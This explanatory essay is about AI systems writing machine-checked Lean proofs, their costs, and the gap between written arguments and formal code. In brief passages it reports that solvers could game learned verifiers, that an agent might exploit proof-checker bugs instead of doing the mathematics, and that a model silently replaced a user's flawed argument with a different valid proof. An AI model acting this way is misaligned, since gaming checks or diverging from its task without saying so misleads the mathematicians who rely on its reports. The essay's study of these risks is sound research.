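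Results from two other models in Pu and colleagues' study support this explanation. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking wrote fewer valid informal proofs than GLM-5.1 but proved more problems in Lean. Nemotron-3-Nano, a small model whose training included many Lean proofs, proved 4% of the undergraduate problems in 32 attempts, while the far more capable GLM-5.1 proved 1%. The rapid rise in *ProofBench* scores is also more consistent with a missing skill than with a fixed limit.

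There is some evidence that the demand for Lean can itself reduce accuracy. Jiang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 for proofs of the FATE-X problems in different ways and graded only the written mathematics:

| Request | Valid written proofs |
|---|---|
| Written proof only | 43% |
| Written proof only, with the Lean statement shown | 39% |
| Lean proof | 33% |
| Lean proof, with an instruction to write the mathematics first | 32% |

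Having to produce Lean seems to have made the model's mathematics worse. But with 100 problems and one attempt at each, a difference of six points could easily be chance, and even ten points is not conclusive. If the effect is real, it would come from asking for both kinds of proof at once, and a developer could avoid it by requesting the written proof first and the Lean version separately.

Training on Lean has mixed effects. Yuan and colleagues tested successive versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. From the base model to the version trained with reinforcement learning, the Lean score rose from 1.25% to 11.25% and accuracy on direct questions rose from 25.9% to 37.0%, but the score on multiple-choice questions about which theorem or method to use fell from 53% to 34%. The comparison didn't include a version trained for the same time on answers alone, so accuracy on direct questions might have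 risen more with that training.

DeepSeek's later models allow a comparison closer to the one needed to measure a legibility tax. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 were built from the same base model, but R1 was trained largely on right answers, while Prover-V2 was specialised in Lean. R1's written proofs were valid more often than Prover-V2's, by 32 percentage points on the FATE-H problems and 24 points on the FATE-X problems. Jiang and colleagues observed that R1 could sometimes find and repair a flaw in its argument, while Prover-V2 tended to start again or reword the same mistake.

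The specialised prover did about as well at written proofs as DeepSeek-V3, a general model from the same base without R1's long reasoning. Lean training therefore seems mostly to have failed to bring the improvement that R1's training did, rather than to have damaged the prover's mathematics. DeepSeek didn't match the two models' data or computing power, so the 32-point gap can't be used to estimate how much accuracy is lost by training for checkable solutions.

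## How formal provers narrowed the gap, and at what price

The models that scored near zero in Lean had to write each proof in one attempt. The leading systems in *ProofBench* can write some code, read the error messages and try again. This process accounts for much of the rise in formal scores, but it takes far more computing power than a single attempt.

### The working loop

A problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) shows the steps. The task is to find every function f from whole numbers to whole numbers such that f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all a and b. The solutions are f(x) = 0 and f(x) = 2x + d for any constant d.

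A system first plans in ordinary language. In *Towards Solving More Challenging IMO Problems via Decoupled Reasoning and Proving*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, to plan a solution to a problem about an unknown function f. Setting a = 0 in the problem's equation gives a formula for f(f(x)), and setting b = 0 then gives one for f(2x). Together they imply that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) − f(0), so f must be linear.

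The next step is to split the plan into lemmas, which are smaller claims that lead to the theorem. In Lean, the system can state each lemma and put "sorry" where its proof should go:

```
theorem imo_2019_p1 (f : ℤ → ℤ)
    (hf : ∀ a b, f (2 * a) + 2 * f b = f (f (a + b))) :
    (∀ x, f x = 0) ∨ ∃ d : ℤ, ∀ x, f x = 2 * x + d := by
  have h1 : ∀ x, f (f x) = 2 * f x + f 0 := by sorry
  have h2 : ∀ x, f (2 * x) = 2 * f x - f 0 := by sorry
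  have h3 : ∀ x y, f (x + y) = f x + f y - f 0 := by sorry
  have h4 : ∃ c : ℤ, ∀ x, f x = c * x + f 0 := by sorry
  sorry
```

This covers the harder half of the problem. The other half is a short check that these functions satisfy the equation.

The system then proves the lemmas one at a time. For h1, an invented first attempt might substitute 0 and x into the equation and leave the rest to `linarith`, a tactic for linear arithmetic:

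```
  intro x
  have h := hf 0 x
  linarith
```

Lean rejects this and reports that `linarith` failed. The substituted equation contains f(2 * 0) and f(f(0 + x)), which the tactic doesn't recognise as f(0) and f(f(x)). Adding the line `simp at h` fixes this by simplifying the equation before `linarith` runs.

If the system keeps failing to prove a lemma, it can split the lemma further, search Mathlib for a useful theorem, or change the plan in case the lemma is false. It repeats these steps until no "sorry" remains.

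Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MathCoPilot*, built a version of this loop that a mathematician can steer. They tried it on 12 problems that GPT-5.4 had failed to prove. The first pass proved nine, and splitting the unproved steps further brought the total to ten. Some of the improvement may be luck, because another plain attempt by GPT-5.4 might also have solved a few. The tenth proof was also of a changed statement, an exact formula for the growth of an integral, whereas the benchmark had asked for a version with rounded numbers.

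Liang and colleagues used different models for planning and proving. Gemini proposed lemmas, and a small specialised prover made up to 128 attempts at each. The prover tended not to use the proved lemmas in proving the main theorem, so the researchers had general-purpose models write the final proof. The system solved five IMO problems from 2000 to 2024 that no open formal prover had been reported to solve. It solved many more when the researchers proved the hardest lemmas by hand or assumed them, so its plans were often good enough and the small prover was the bottleneck.

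### Why exact feedback helps

Training a solver for checkable work can raise its accuracy if the feedback brings it closer to its ceiling. Lean's feedback requires only a correct statement of the theorem, with no answer key or human grader. A solver also can't earn a reward by sounding convincing, as it sometimes could with the learned verifiers in prover–verifier games. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proof scripts suit language models because the checker rejects nonsense and the model has to try again. Invalid proofs waste computing power, but they don't enter the training data as successes.

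A Lean error message identifies the line that failed and the goal that remains, but a training method that rewards only finished proofs discards this information. *FormalMATH* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested provers on 5,560 problems in Lean. Reinforcement learning raised DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5's score only from 8.97% to 10.18%. The paper attributes such small gains partly to scarce rewards. An informal solution with a small flaw may still reach the right answer, but one misplaced tactic makes a Lean proof fail.

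Lemmas give the solver more to learn from, because Lean checks each one separately. An attempt that proves four lemmas out of five has made measurable progress even if it doesn't prove the theorem.

Lean may also help a model find new results. Anthropic reports that its model Claude seems to use partial Lean proofs to test its ideas, much as it runs numerical simulations. This observation didn't come from a controlled comparison, so it doesn't show how much Lean contributes.

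### Whether Lean training weakens reasoning

Liang and colleagues argue that rewarding solvers for proofs that Lean accepts teaches them to avoid deep reasoning. A prover gets the same reward whether it finds an idea or breaks the problem into trivial pieces that automatic tactics can finish. The second approach often works on easy problems, but hard ones have too many combinations to try.

Their example is three attempts at the 2019 problem by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, then the strongest public formal prover. In two, the prover substituted many values into the equation and passed the results to automatic tactics. In the other, it asserted the final form of f without first showing that f had to be linear. None of the three contained the identity for f(x + y) that makes the problem manageable.

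They also tested whether Lean training had damaged a prover's ordinary mathematics. Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B started from a general mathematics model, and Liang and colleagues gave both models problems with plain answers:

| Test | General model | After Lean training |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, one attempt | 83.6% | 78.7% |
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 16.7% | 11.0% |
| AIME 2024, best of 8 attempts | 43.3% | 32.0% |
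| AIME 2024, best of 16 attempts | 46.7% | 40.9% |

This is evidence of a loss, and the comparison may understate the legibility tax because its baseline is the model before Lean training. A solver given the same amount of extra training on right answers would probably have scored higher than this baseline.

The test is weaker evidence about what caused the losses. The prover is a distilled model, and *FormalMATH* describes it as having learned from a larger model's written proofs. It acquired its Lean skills by imitation, so its losses don't isolate the effect of rewarding Lean success. Heavy training on any narrow task can make a model worse at others. The test also compared only one pair of models, and the AIME has just 30 problems.

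Yu, Peng and colleagues' figures allow a more direct check of the claim about shallow tactics. They examined 100 failed proofs from each of several provers, including DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 before and after reinforcement learning. That prover misused automatic tactics in 62% of its failed proofs before the training and 65% after, a difference well within chance. If the reward were the main cause of the misuse, the increase should have been larger. The prover may have learned it earlier, from the proofs it imitated. Kimina, the prover whose ordinary mathematics had got worse, had the lowest rate of misuse, at 43%.

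Yuan and colleagues also found mixed results across successive versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. Accuracy on direct questions rose, but the choice of methods got worse. Narrow training does seem to leave provers less adaptable. When Zhang and colleagues gave two specialised provers a theorem about numerical methods for differential equations, both wrote repetitive commentary until they ran out of space, and neither produced valid Lean. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 produced Lean proofs of the same theorem, although these assumed much of the underlying analysis.

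By late 2026 general-purpose models had caught up with specialised provers on *ProofBench*. Their developers have evidently found ways to combine strong Lean skills with strong reasoning. This suggests that Lean training need not damage reasoning, though it doesn't refute the concern about training on Lean success alone.

### Planning in ordinary language first

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much a written plan helps. They gave three general-purpose models 21 problems, once telling them to work directly from the Lean statement and once telling them to write an informal proof first. Planning first raised the number of successes from 10 to 20 out of 63 attempts.

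| Subject, nine attempts each | Lean directly | Informal proof first |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiation | 0 | 6 |
| Precalculus | 5 | 7 |
| Algebra | 3 | 4 |
| Multivariable calculus | 2 | 3 |
| Integrals, series and other (27 attempts) | 0 | 0 |

All three models improved, but six of the ten extra successes came from three differentiation problems, so the benefit could be much smaller or larger on another set. Many attempts were still unfinished, with "sorry" appearing in 23 attempts with a plan and 19 without one. For one integral, all three models found the right argument, but none could finish it in Lean.

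The 21 problems came from *FormalMATH*, whose own experiment has a reputation for showing that informal guidance hurts. Yu, Peng and colleagues compared three ways of using DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 on 425 problems, with up to 3,200 attempts at each:

| Version of the prover | Lean only | With its own informal reasoning | With a supplied solution as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 50.6% | 49.2% |
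| After reinforcement learning | 49.8% | 51.7% | 51.2% |

Informal reasoning helped in every case, though a solution supplied from outside helped less than the prover's own reasoning. The difference between the last two columns is about six problems for the first version and two for the second, so it could easily be due to chance.

The two studies therefore agree more than their summaries suggest. In *MathCoPilot*, each model wrote its own plan, so it could choose an argument it was able to express in Lean. In *FormalMATH*, the prover had to follow somebody else's solution, which might skip cases that Lean requires. The models differed too, and a large general-purpose model from 2026 can probably follow an unfamiliar argument more easily than a small prover from 2024. The number of attempts also matters, because a prover with 3,200 tries may find by luck what a plan would have provided from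 the start.

Supplied solutions can also be wrong. One example in *FormalMATH* is to prove that no whole numbers satisfy x³ + y⁴ = 7. Without a supplied solution, the prover succeeded by using remainders after division by 13. Lean rejected its attempt based on an informal solution, which claimed that remainders after division by 7 lead to a contradiction. They do not: if x = 3 and y = 1, then x³ + y⁴ = 28, which leaves the same remainder as 7 when divided by 7. Yu, Peng and colleagues call the outline correct at a high level and blame the failure on missing detail, but no amount of detail could have completed that proof.

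### The same competitions, with and without Lean

The 2025 IMO gives the closest comparison between informal and formal systems. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 of 42 points, the equivalent of five complete solutions (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Harmonic's system, Aristotle, proved five of the six problems in Lean (Kumar, 2026, *When AI Learned to Prove*). At this level of difficulty, requiring a machine-checked proof did not reduce the number of problems the best systems solved.

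Formal proving may still have taken longer. In 2024 Google DeepMind's formal systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six IMO problems but needed up to three days for some of them. Human contestants have nine hours for all six. Informal systems can also require a lot of computation. Shao and colleagues' system, which also solved five problems from 2025, could run 4,096 checks on a hard problem before rewriting anything, and Lean would have made most of those checks unnecessary.

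At the 2026 IMO, a language model from the Chinese company RedNote earned all 42 points. 24 Канал's *Математичний тріумф машин* (2026) reports that a Huawei model also earned a perfect score. A formal system would have to prove all six problems to match them.

The gap on the Putnam was much wider in 2025. Liang and colleagues cite human-verified results of over 80% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in ordinary language and under 8% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in Lean. Shao and colleagues' informal system later came close to a perfect score on the 2024 exam. These comparisons use different models and partly different problems, and their specialised provers are now old. Later results on *ProofBench* suggest current systems would do far better in Lean.

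### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Once a system can finish a formal proof, the remaining drawback is the effort it takes. In August 2026 Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Unlike AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics, this project only checked a known theorem, so it is a fairly pure example of the effort that checkability requires.

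Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 129 pages, and the Lean version has 13 million lines, or about 100,000 per page of the original. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* puts the length at 10.5 million lines without automatically generated boilerplate, or about 80,000 per page. Much of this is background that Wiles could cite but Claude had to prove, because Mathlib contained only a small part of the mathematics he relied on. It includes the necessary cases of several deep theorems by other mathematicians. The ratio therefore overstates how much longer an argument becomes when a model translates it into Lean.

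During the run, dozens of copies of the model worked in parallel for 11 days and produced about six billion tokens. If a line of Lean averages 20 tokens, the finished proof without boilerplate accounts for 3% or 4% of that output. The rest presumably went on plans, failed attempts and checks. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, the output would cost about $150,000, not counting the text the model had to read.

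The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that researchers at Columbia University had built. According to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab involved, the platform kept all the statements in one structure, linked by their proofs. An agent could look up which theorems were still open, prove one and share it with the others. The platform also stored a plain-language description of each theorem so that agents could find and reuse theorems.

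This is the same loop on a much larger scale, with 29,511 theorems in the final proof. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones. On the third day, one agent pointed out an error in another's informal argument about modular functions, and the second agent dropped its planned route. Finding such a mistake in the plan takes much less work than finding it after days of failed Lean proofs.

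People wrote no mathematics during the run, and the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. They occasionally set priorities, for instance by asking for one of the deep theorems to be finished soon. But the run depended on a lot of earlier human work. Mathematicians had written Mathlib and a simplified account of Wiles's argument, and the final proof includes 106 files adapted from two earlier formalisation projects. One of these, at Imperial College London, was funded from October 2024 and was expected to take years.

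Smaller projects need much less. Anthropic's researchers used three personal subscriptions over three days to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Kumar, who had no experience with Lean, worked with Claude to verify 22 theorems.

### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Software developers have long known that machine-checked proofs take a lot of work. Verifying the 8,700 lines of C code in the operating system kernel seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). For CompCert, a verified C compiler, Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports eight times as many lines of proof as of code. Few projects can spare that much labor, so most developers test their programs on many inputs and accept that some bugs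 will remain.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes an attempt to replace such tests with proofs. Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. They started with fuzzing tests, which feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs to check for crashes. Each test became a formal claim, which Claude then had to prove, that the library would not crash on any input up to a set size.

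Claude wrote proofs that 239 fuzz-test entry points don't crash on inputs under 64 MB (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). The proofs are in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

| Project | What the proof covers | Length of the proof | Reported effort |
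|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem, 2005 | A theorem first proved with computer help in 1976 | About 60,000 lines | – |
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 lines | 20 person-years |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, 2026 | An argument of 129 pages | 13 million lines | 11 days, about 6 billion output tokens |
| Software libraries, 2026 | 239 tests of 123 libraries | About 180 million lines | – |

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the figure for the four-colour theorem, which concerns the colouring of maps. Georges Gonthier led the formal proof of the theorem. The two projects from 2026 are hundreds or thousands of times longer than that proof, partly because they cover more ground, but machine-written proofs also seem to be wordy. Anthropic says most of the Fermat proof isn't yet in a form that Mathlib would accept.

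OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. If one line of C compiled to five instructions, that would be about 170 lines of proof per line of C, compared with 23 for seL4. The seL4 proof also establishes much more, since it shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, while most of the new proofs show only that a program doesn't crash. Claude therefore probably needs many more lines than human experts to prove the same thing. The extra length matters less than it would for people, because a model can write the lines easily and a program checks them.

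Requiring checkable programs also made the software more correct. A proof that a program never crashes can't succeed if a bug makes it crash, so a failed proof shows the developer where to look. Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text files. It prepared fixes for the bugs and had to repair the code before it could complete the proofs.

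## What a machine-checked proof leaves unchecked

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for people to read. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

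A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematicians could then be sure the hypothesis was true but couldn't explain why. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," said Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026).

### Four questions about Lean code

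Eight days before the release, Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. They appear in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena:

1. Does the Lean statement match the theorem as people understand it?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, the program that checks each inference?

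To illustrate the first question, Buzzard gives a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as meaningful, but nobody can prove it, so people would soon notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If somebody added the assumption that n is less than 3, no n would meet both conditions, and Lean would accept a very short proof of a statement that applies to no numbers.

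This question was easy to answer for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib already contained a statement that experts had vetted. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Other theorems require much more reading. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of a large part of algebra. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. These include definitions of the "sporadic" groups, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

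The Lean code that comes with a paper doesn't always state the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, with Lean code for 290 of the results, and in about 38 cases the code leaves out the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covers the main theorem, but a reader who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it does.

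The second question depends mostly on hardware. When Buzzard tried to compile Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof, including Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled without errors. He ran his checks with Claude Code, also an Anthropic product, but other people independently produced the same exported proof file.

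The third question matters because code can compile and end in a theorem with the right name while proving something else, for example by redefining a term or adding a convenient axiom. To rule out a changed statement, volunteers wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and relied only on Mathlib. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly the one in that file. Sutherland also listed the axioms the theorem depends on and found only Lean's three standard ones. An unfinished step marked "sorry" would have appeared in that list.

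The fourth question became more pressing during 2026. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs, and that people discovered several in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers. Some feared that an AI agent would exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner has seen no agent try this unless asked to.

The usual protection against a bug in a checker is to run several checkers written by different programmers, since they are unlikely to share the bug. Breitner went further and wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. That guarantee assumes standard set theory. Con-leche accepted the whole Riemann proof in just over three minutes. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it too, all working from an exported copy that can't run any code of its own.

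Only the first question required people to understand mathematics, which meant reading one short statement and the Mathlib definitions behind it. As a result, certification took a day, and nobody learned from it how the proof works.

### A wrong argument with a correct Lean proof

Alpöge released only Lean code, so readers had no written argument to confuse it with. More often, an AI developer publishes a paper with Lean code, and readers may assume the code checks the paper. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows why that assumption can be wrong.

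Their simplest example is the claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The claim is true, but they wrote a faulty proof of it:

p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² ≥ 0, because both factors are at least 0.

The factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0, p(x) is 1 but the product is −1. The reason given is also wrong, since x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which can't be negative when x ≥ −1, because the first factor is a square and the second is at least 0.

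Bastounis and colleagues gave the faulty proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked it to write the argument in Lean. It returned a correct Lean proof that used the right factorisation. A correct proof of this kind could look like this:

```
theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) (by linarith)
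```

A faithful translation would have put the wrong factorisation in the second line, and Lean would have rejected it, alerting the user to the mistake. Instead, the Lean proof compiles, so the user doesn't find out that the written proof is wrong.

A correct written argument can also go unchecked. In another test, the written proof showed that a certain sum is at least 0 by first changing the coordinates of a matrix. The model's Lean proof skipped that step and used the symmetry of the matrix directly. Both proofs are valid, but Lean checked only the second.

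This happens because such systems revise their Lean code until Lean accepts it as a proof of the theorem, and any valid proof will do. If the written argument contains an error, the system can succeed only by departing from it. The result is useful to someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it hides the errors that someone checking the paper wants to find.

### Four derivatives or five

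The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For decades mathematicians didn't know whether a smooth flow could in finite time develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can, and published a paper and Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found they differ in places.

One difference concerns a lemma about an equation Nφ = F, where N takes the derivative of φ in a fixed direction. The lemma limits the size of the solution and its first m derivatives in terms of F and its derivatives:

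- in the paper, ‖N⁻¹F‖ ≤ C × (the size of F and its first m + 4 derivatives);
- in Lean, ‖N⁻¹F‖ ≤ K × (the size of F and its first m + 5 derivatives).

Here C and K are constants that don't depend on F. The two versions differ because the proofs use different exponents in a sum over waves. Both proofs split F into waves, each with a frequency k. Solving the equation divides each wave by a number that can be as small as about 1/(1 + |k|), which uses up one derivative of F. Taking m derivatives of the solution uses up m more. The paper starts with m + 4 derivatives, which leaves terms that shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³. The frequencies form a two-dimensional grid, where such a sum is finite if the exponent is greater than 2, so 3 is enough. The Lean proof uses a similar sum with exponent 4, so it needs m + 5 derivatives.

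The paper's reasoning at this point is standard and looks right, but Lean hasn't checked it. This matters little for the main theorem, because the functions involved are smooth, meaning they have derivatives of every order. But a mathematician who wanted to use the lemma for a function with only m + 4 well-behaved derivatives would have to check the written argument, since the Lean version doesn't cover that case.

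A second, larger discrepancy concerns a bound on a term involving pressure, which the paper uses to show that two solutions must be equal. The paper's bound depends only on the size of the difference between the solutions. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, so it can't replace the paper's version. The paper cites a published theorem about a family of operators, while the Lean proof uses a simpler fact about them. The system may have avoided the cited theorem because formalising it would have taken more work.

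Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. They present only two worked examples from a paper of more than 120 pages, too few to estimate how common such differences are. GPT-6 Astra confirmed both differences in about three minutes each, though the researchers had told it which passages they suspected. So a model can help with the comparison, at least when someone tells it which passages to check.

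The theorem that OpenAI stated in Lean is secure, because Lean checked a complete proof of it. The written proof still needs the same scrutiny as any other long paper, because the Lean code doesn't verify the argument a reader would follow to learn how a singularity forms.

### Why no program can translate every text

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that perfectly faithful translation is impossible in general. Their argument relies on definitions that might not define anything. Suppose a textbook contains an equation involving a natural number n. It defines N as the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(N + 1), and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

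If the equation is 2x = n, then N is 1, because 2x = 0 has a solution and 2x = 1 doesn't. So r is 1/2 and the remark is true. But if the equation is x + y = n, it has a solution for every n, namely x = n and y = 0. Then neither N nor r exists, so the remark doesn't refer to anything. A faithful translator should translate the first text and refuse the second.

Lean won't expose the problem. Its function for finding the smallest number in a set must return a value even when the set is empty, and Mathlib makes that value 0. In the second text, N would therefore be 0 and r would be 1, and Lean would accept the remark because 4 = 1 + 2 + 1.

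To avoid this, the translator must know whether N exists. No program can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers, which is the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem. Deciding whether N exists is even harder, because it means deciding whether there is any n for which the equation has no solution. When the equations have at least nine unknowns besides n, no program could decide this in all cases, even with a device that solved the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. More complicated definitions lead to harder problems, with no limit to the difficulty.

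The result is about a translator that must handle every possible text. Similarly, no program can decide the truth of every statement in arithmetic, yet AI systems still prove theorems. Human translators have no general method for these cases, but a cautious one would write "if N exists, then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1", and an AI system could do the same. This changes the text slightly, but it makes the hidden assumption visible, so a reader can ask whether it holds.

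The theorem also doesn't explain the differences in the Navier–Stokes work. Anyone comparing the two lemmas can see that one has four extra derivatives and the other has five. The likelier explanation is that Lean accepts any valid proof, so nothing in the process rewarded staying close to the paper. Bastounis and colleagues informally describe faithful translation as harder than any computational problem, but their result sets no minimum on how often a good translator makes mistakes on the texts that mathematicians actually write.

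### Checking the translation

Current translators make serious mistakes. In spring 2026 Meta reported that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Meta said in its paper that 56% of the target statements in one book had Lean versions, but a Lean user who looked through them couldn't find one without a fatal error. Another user found that in algebraic geometry the system had proved only what Mathlib already contained. Meta had tried to check that the translations were faithful but, as Bastounis and colleagues point out, left most of this work to other AI models.

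In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses Lean to find the first wrong step in a written proof. If a proof derives b from a and then c from b, a Lean proof that a implies c leaves both steps unchecked, so the system breaks the argument into small steps and checks the suspicious ones separately. In the cubic example, it would use Lean to check the factorisation itself.

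The other trap is a Lean statement that differs from the step it should express. A language model compares the two and gives three scores between 0 and 1: one for the assumptions, one for the conclusion and one for the meaning as a whole. The system combines them as

faithfulness = √(assumptions × conclusion) × overall meaning

Suppose a written step makes a claim about every even number, but the Lean version covers only multiples of 4. The model might score the match between the two at 0.5 for the assumptions, 1 for the conclusion and 0.6 for the overall meaning, which gives a combined score of about 0.42. If the conclusion has changed and scores 0, the combined score is 0, however well the rest matches. If a score is too low, the system rewrites the Lean statement and tries again.

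Wang and colleagues tested the system on proofs that experts had labelled. They counted its answer as right if it identified the exact first wrong step or correctly reported that there was none.

| Test set | GPT-5.4 judging directly | FaithSieve with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 350 olympiad problems | 72.3% | 81.4% |
| 200 university problems | 75.0% | 84.5% |

The gain of nine or ten points is substantial, but the system still gave the wrong verdict on almost one olympiad proof in five. Some of the gain may come from examining each proof in smaller pieces, which could help even without Lean. A language model assigns the faithfulness scores, so they lack the certainty of Lean's verdicts. The test measures how well the system finds errors, so it gives only indirect evidence about how often its translations are faithful.

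People can also translate a proof into Lean statement by statement to see where it fails. On the day that Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. About ninety people and their coding agents then translated it. McBurnett reports that they found 293 statements that were false as printed, and one necessary step that was equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. Masullo wrote his proof for people to read, but it didn't establish its conclusion. The participants could discover this because they tried to formalise his argument instead of looking for any proof that Lean would accept.

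### Whether an unreadable proof is enough

The mathematician Terence Tao announced the Riemann result together with two others in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He ordered them by how "digested" they were. The first two concern fluids with no outside force acting on them. The Navier–Stokes proof is separate from the one OpenAI announced in September.

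| Result | What people can read | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity in the Euler equations | A readable proof | Yes |
| Singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations | A paper with a clear general strategy, which still needs proper writing | Yes |
| Generalised Riemann hypothesis | Nothing yet | Yes |

The last column is the same in every row, so a reader who cared only about certainty would have no reason to rank them.

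In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue that a real solution needs both a logical proof, which a machine can check without understanding it, and an intelligible proof, whose ideas mathematicians can grasp, discuss and use again. In the past, nobody could construct a very complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas, so the two usually came together. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one. De Toffoli and Duede argue that intelligible but incomplete proofs can also block progress, because nobody knows whether to build on them.

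Their argument is strong for Navier–Stokes. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) had pointed out that a solution would hardly change how engineers and weather forecasters calculate flows. Most of its value would lie in new ideas, and he feared that a largely AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of them. The argument is somewhat weaker for the Riemann hypothesis, because number theorists have proved many results on the assumption that it is true, and those results are now theorems whether or not anyone understands Alpöge's proof.

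Others put reliability first. Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to stack spheres and later led its formal verification. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), he writes that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science and civilisation. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the Riemann proof to stand because a Lean certificate is the strongest check available. Aaronson also thought it would take years to extract the ideas. On this view, explanation is valuable but can come after the certificate.

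In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede add that a proof is special because people can in principle check it without trusting anyone. This is a weaker objection to Lean than it may seem, because anybody with about 100 GB of memory can download the Riemann proof and run the checkers. They have to trust the checkers and the statement, but not Alpöge, Claude or a referee. A mathematician who relies on a long written proof outside their own field usually has to trust specialists. But De Toffoli and Duede are still right that running a program doesn't give anyone a reason they can grasp.

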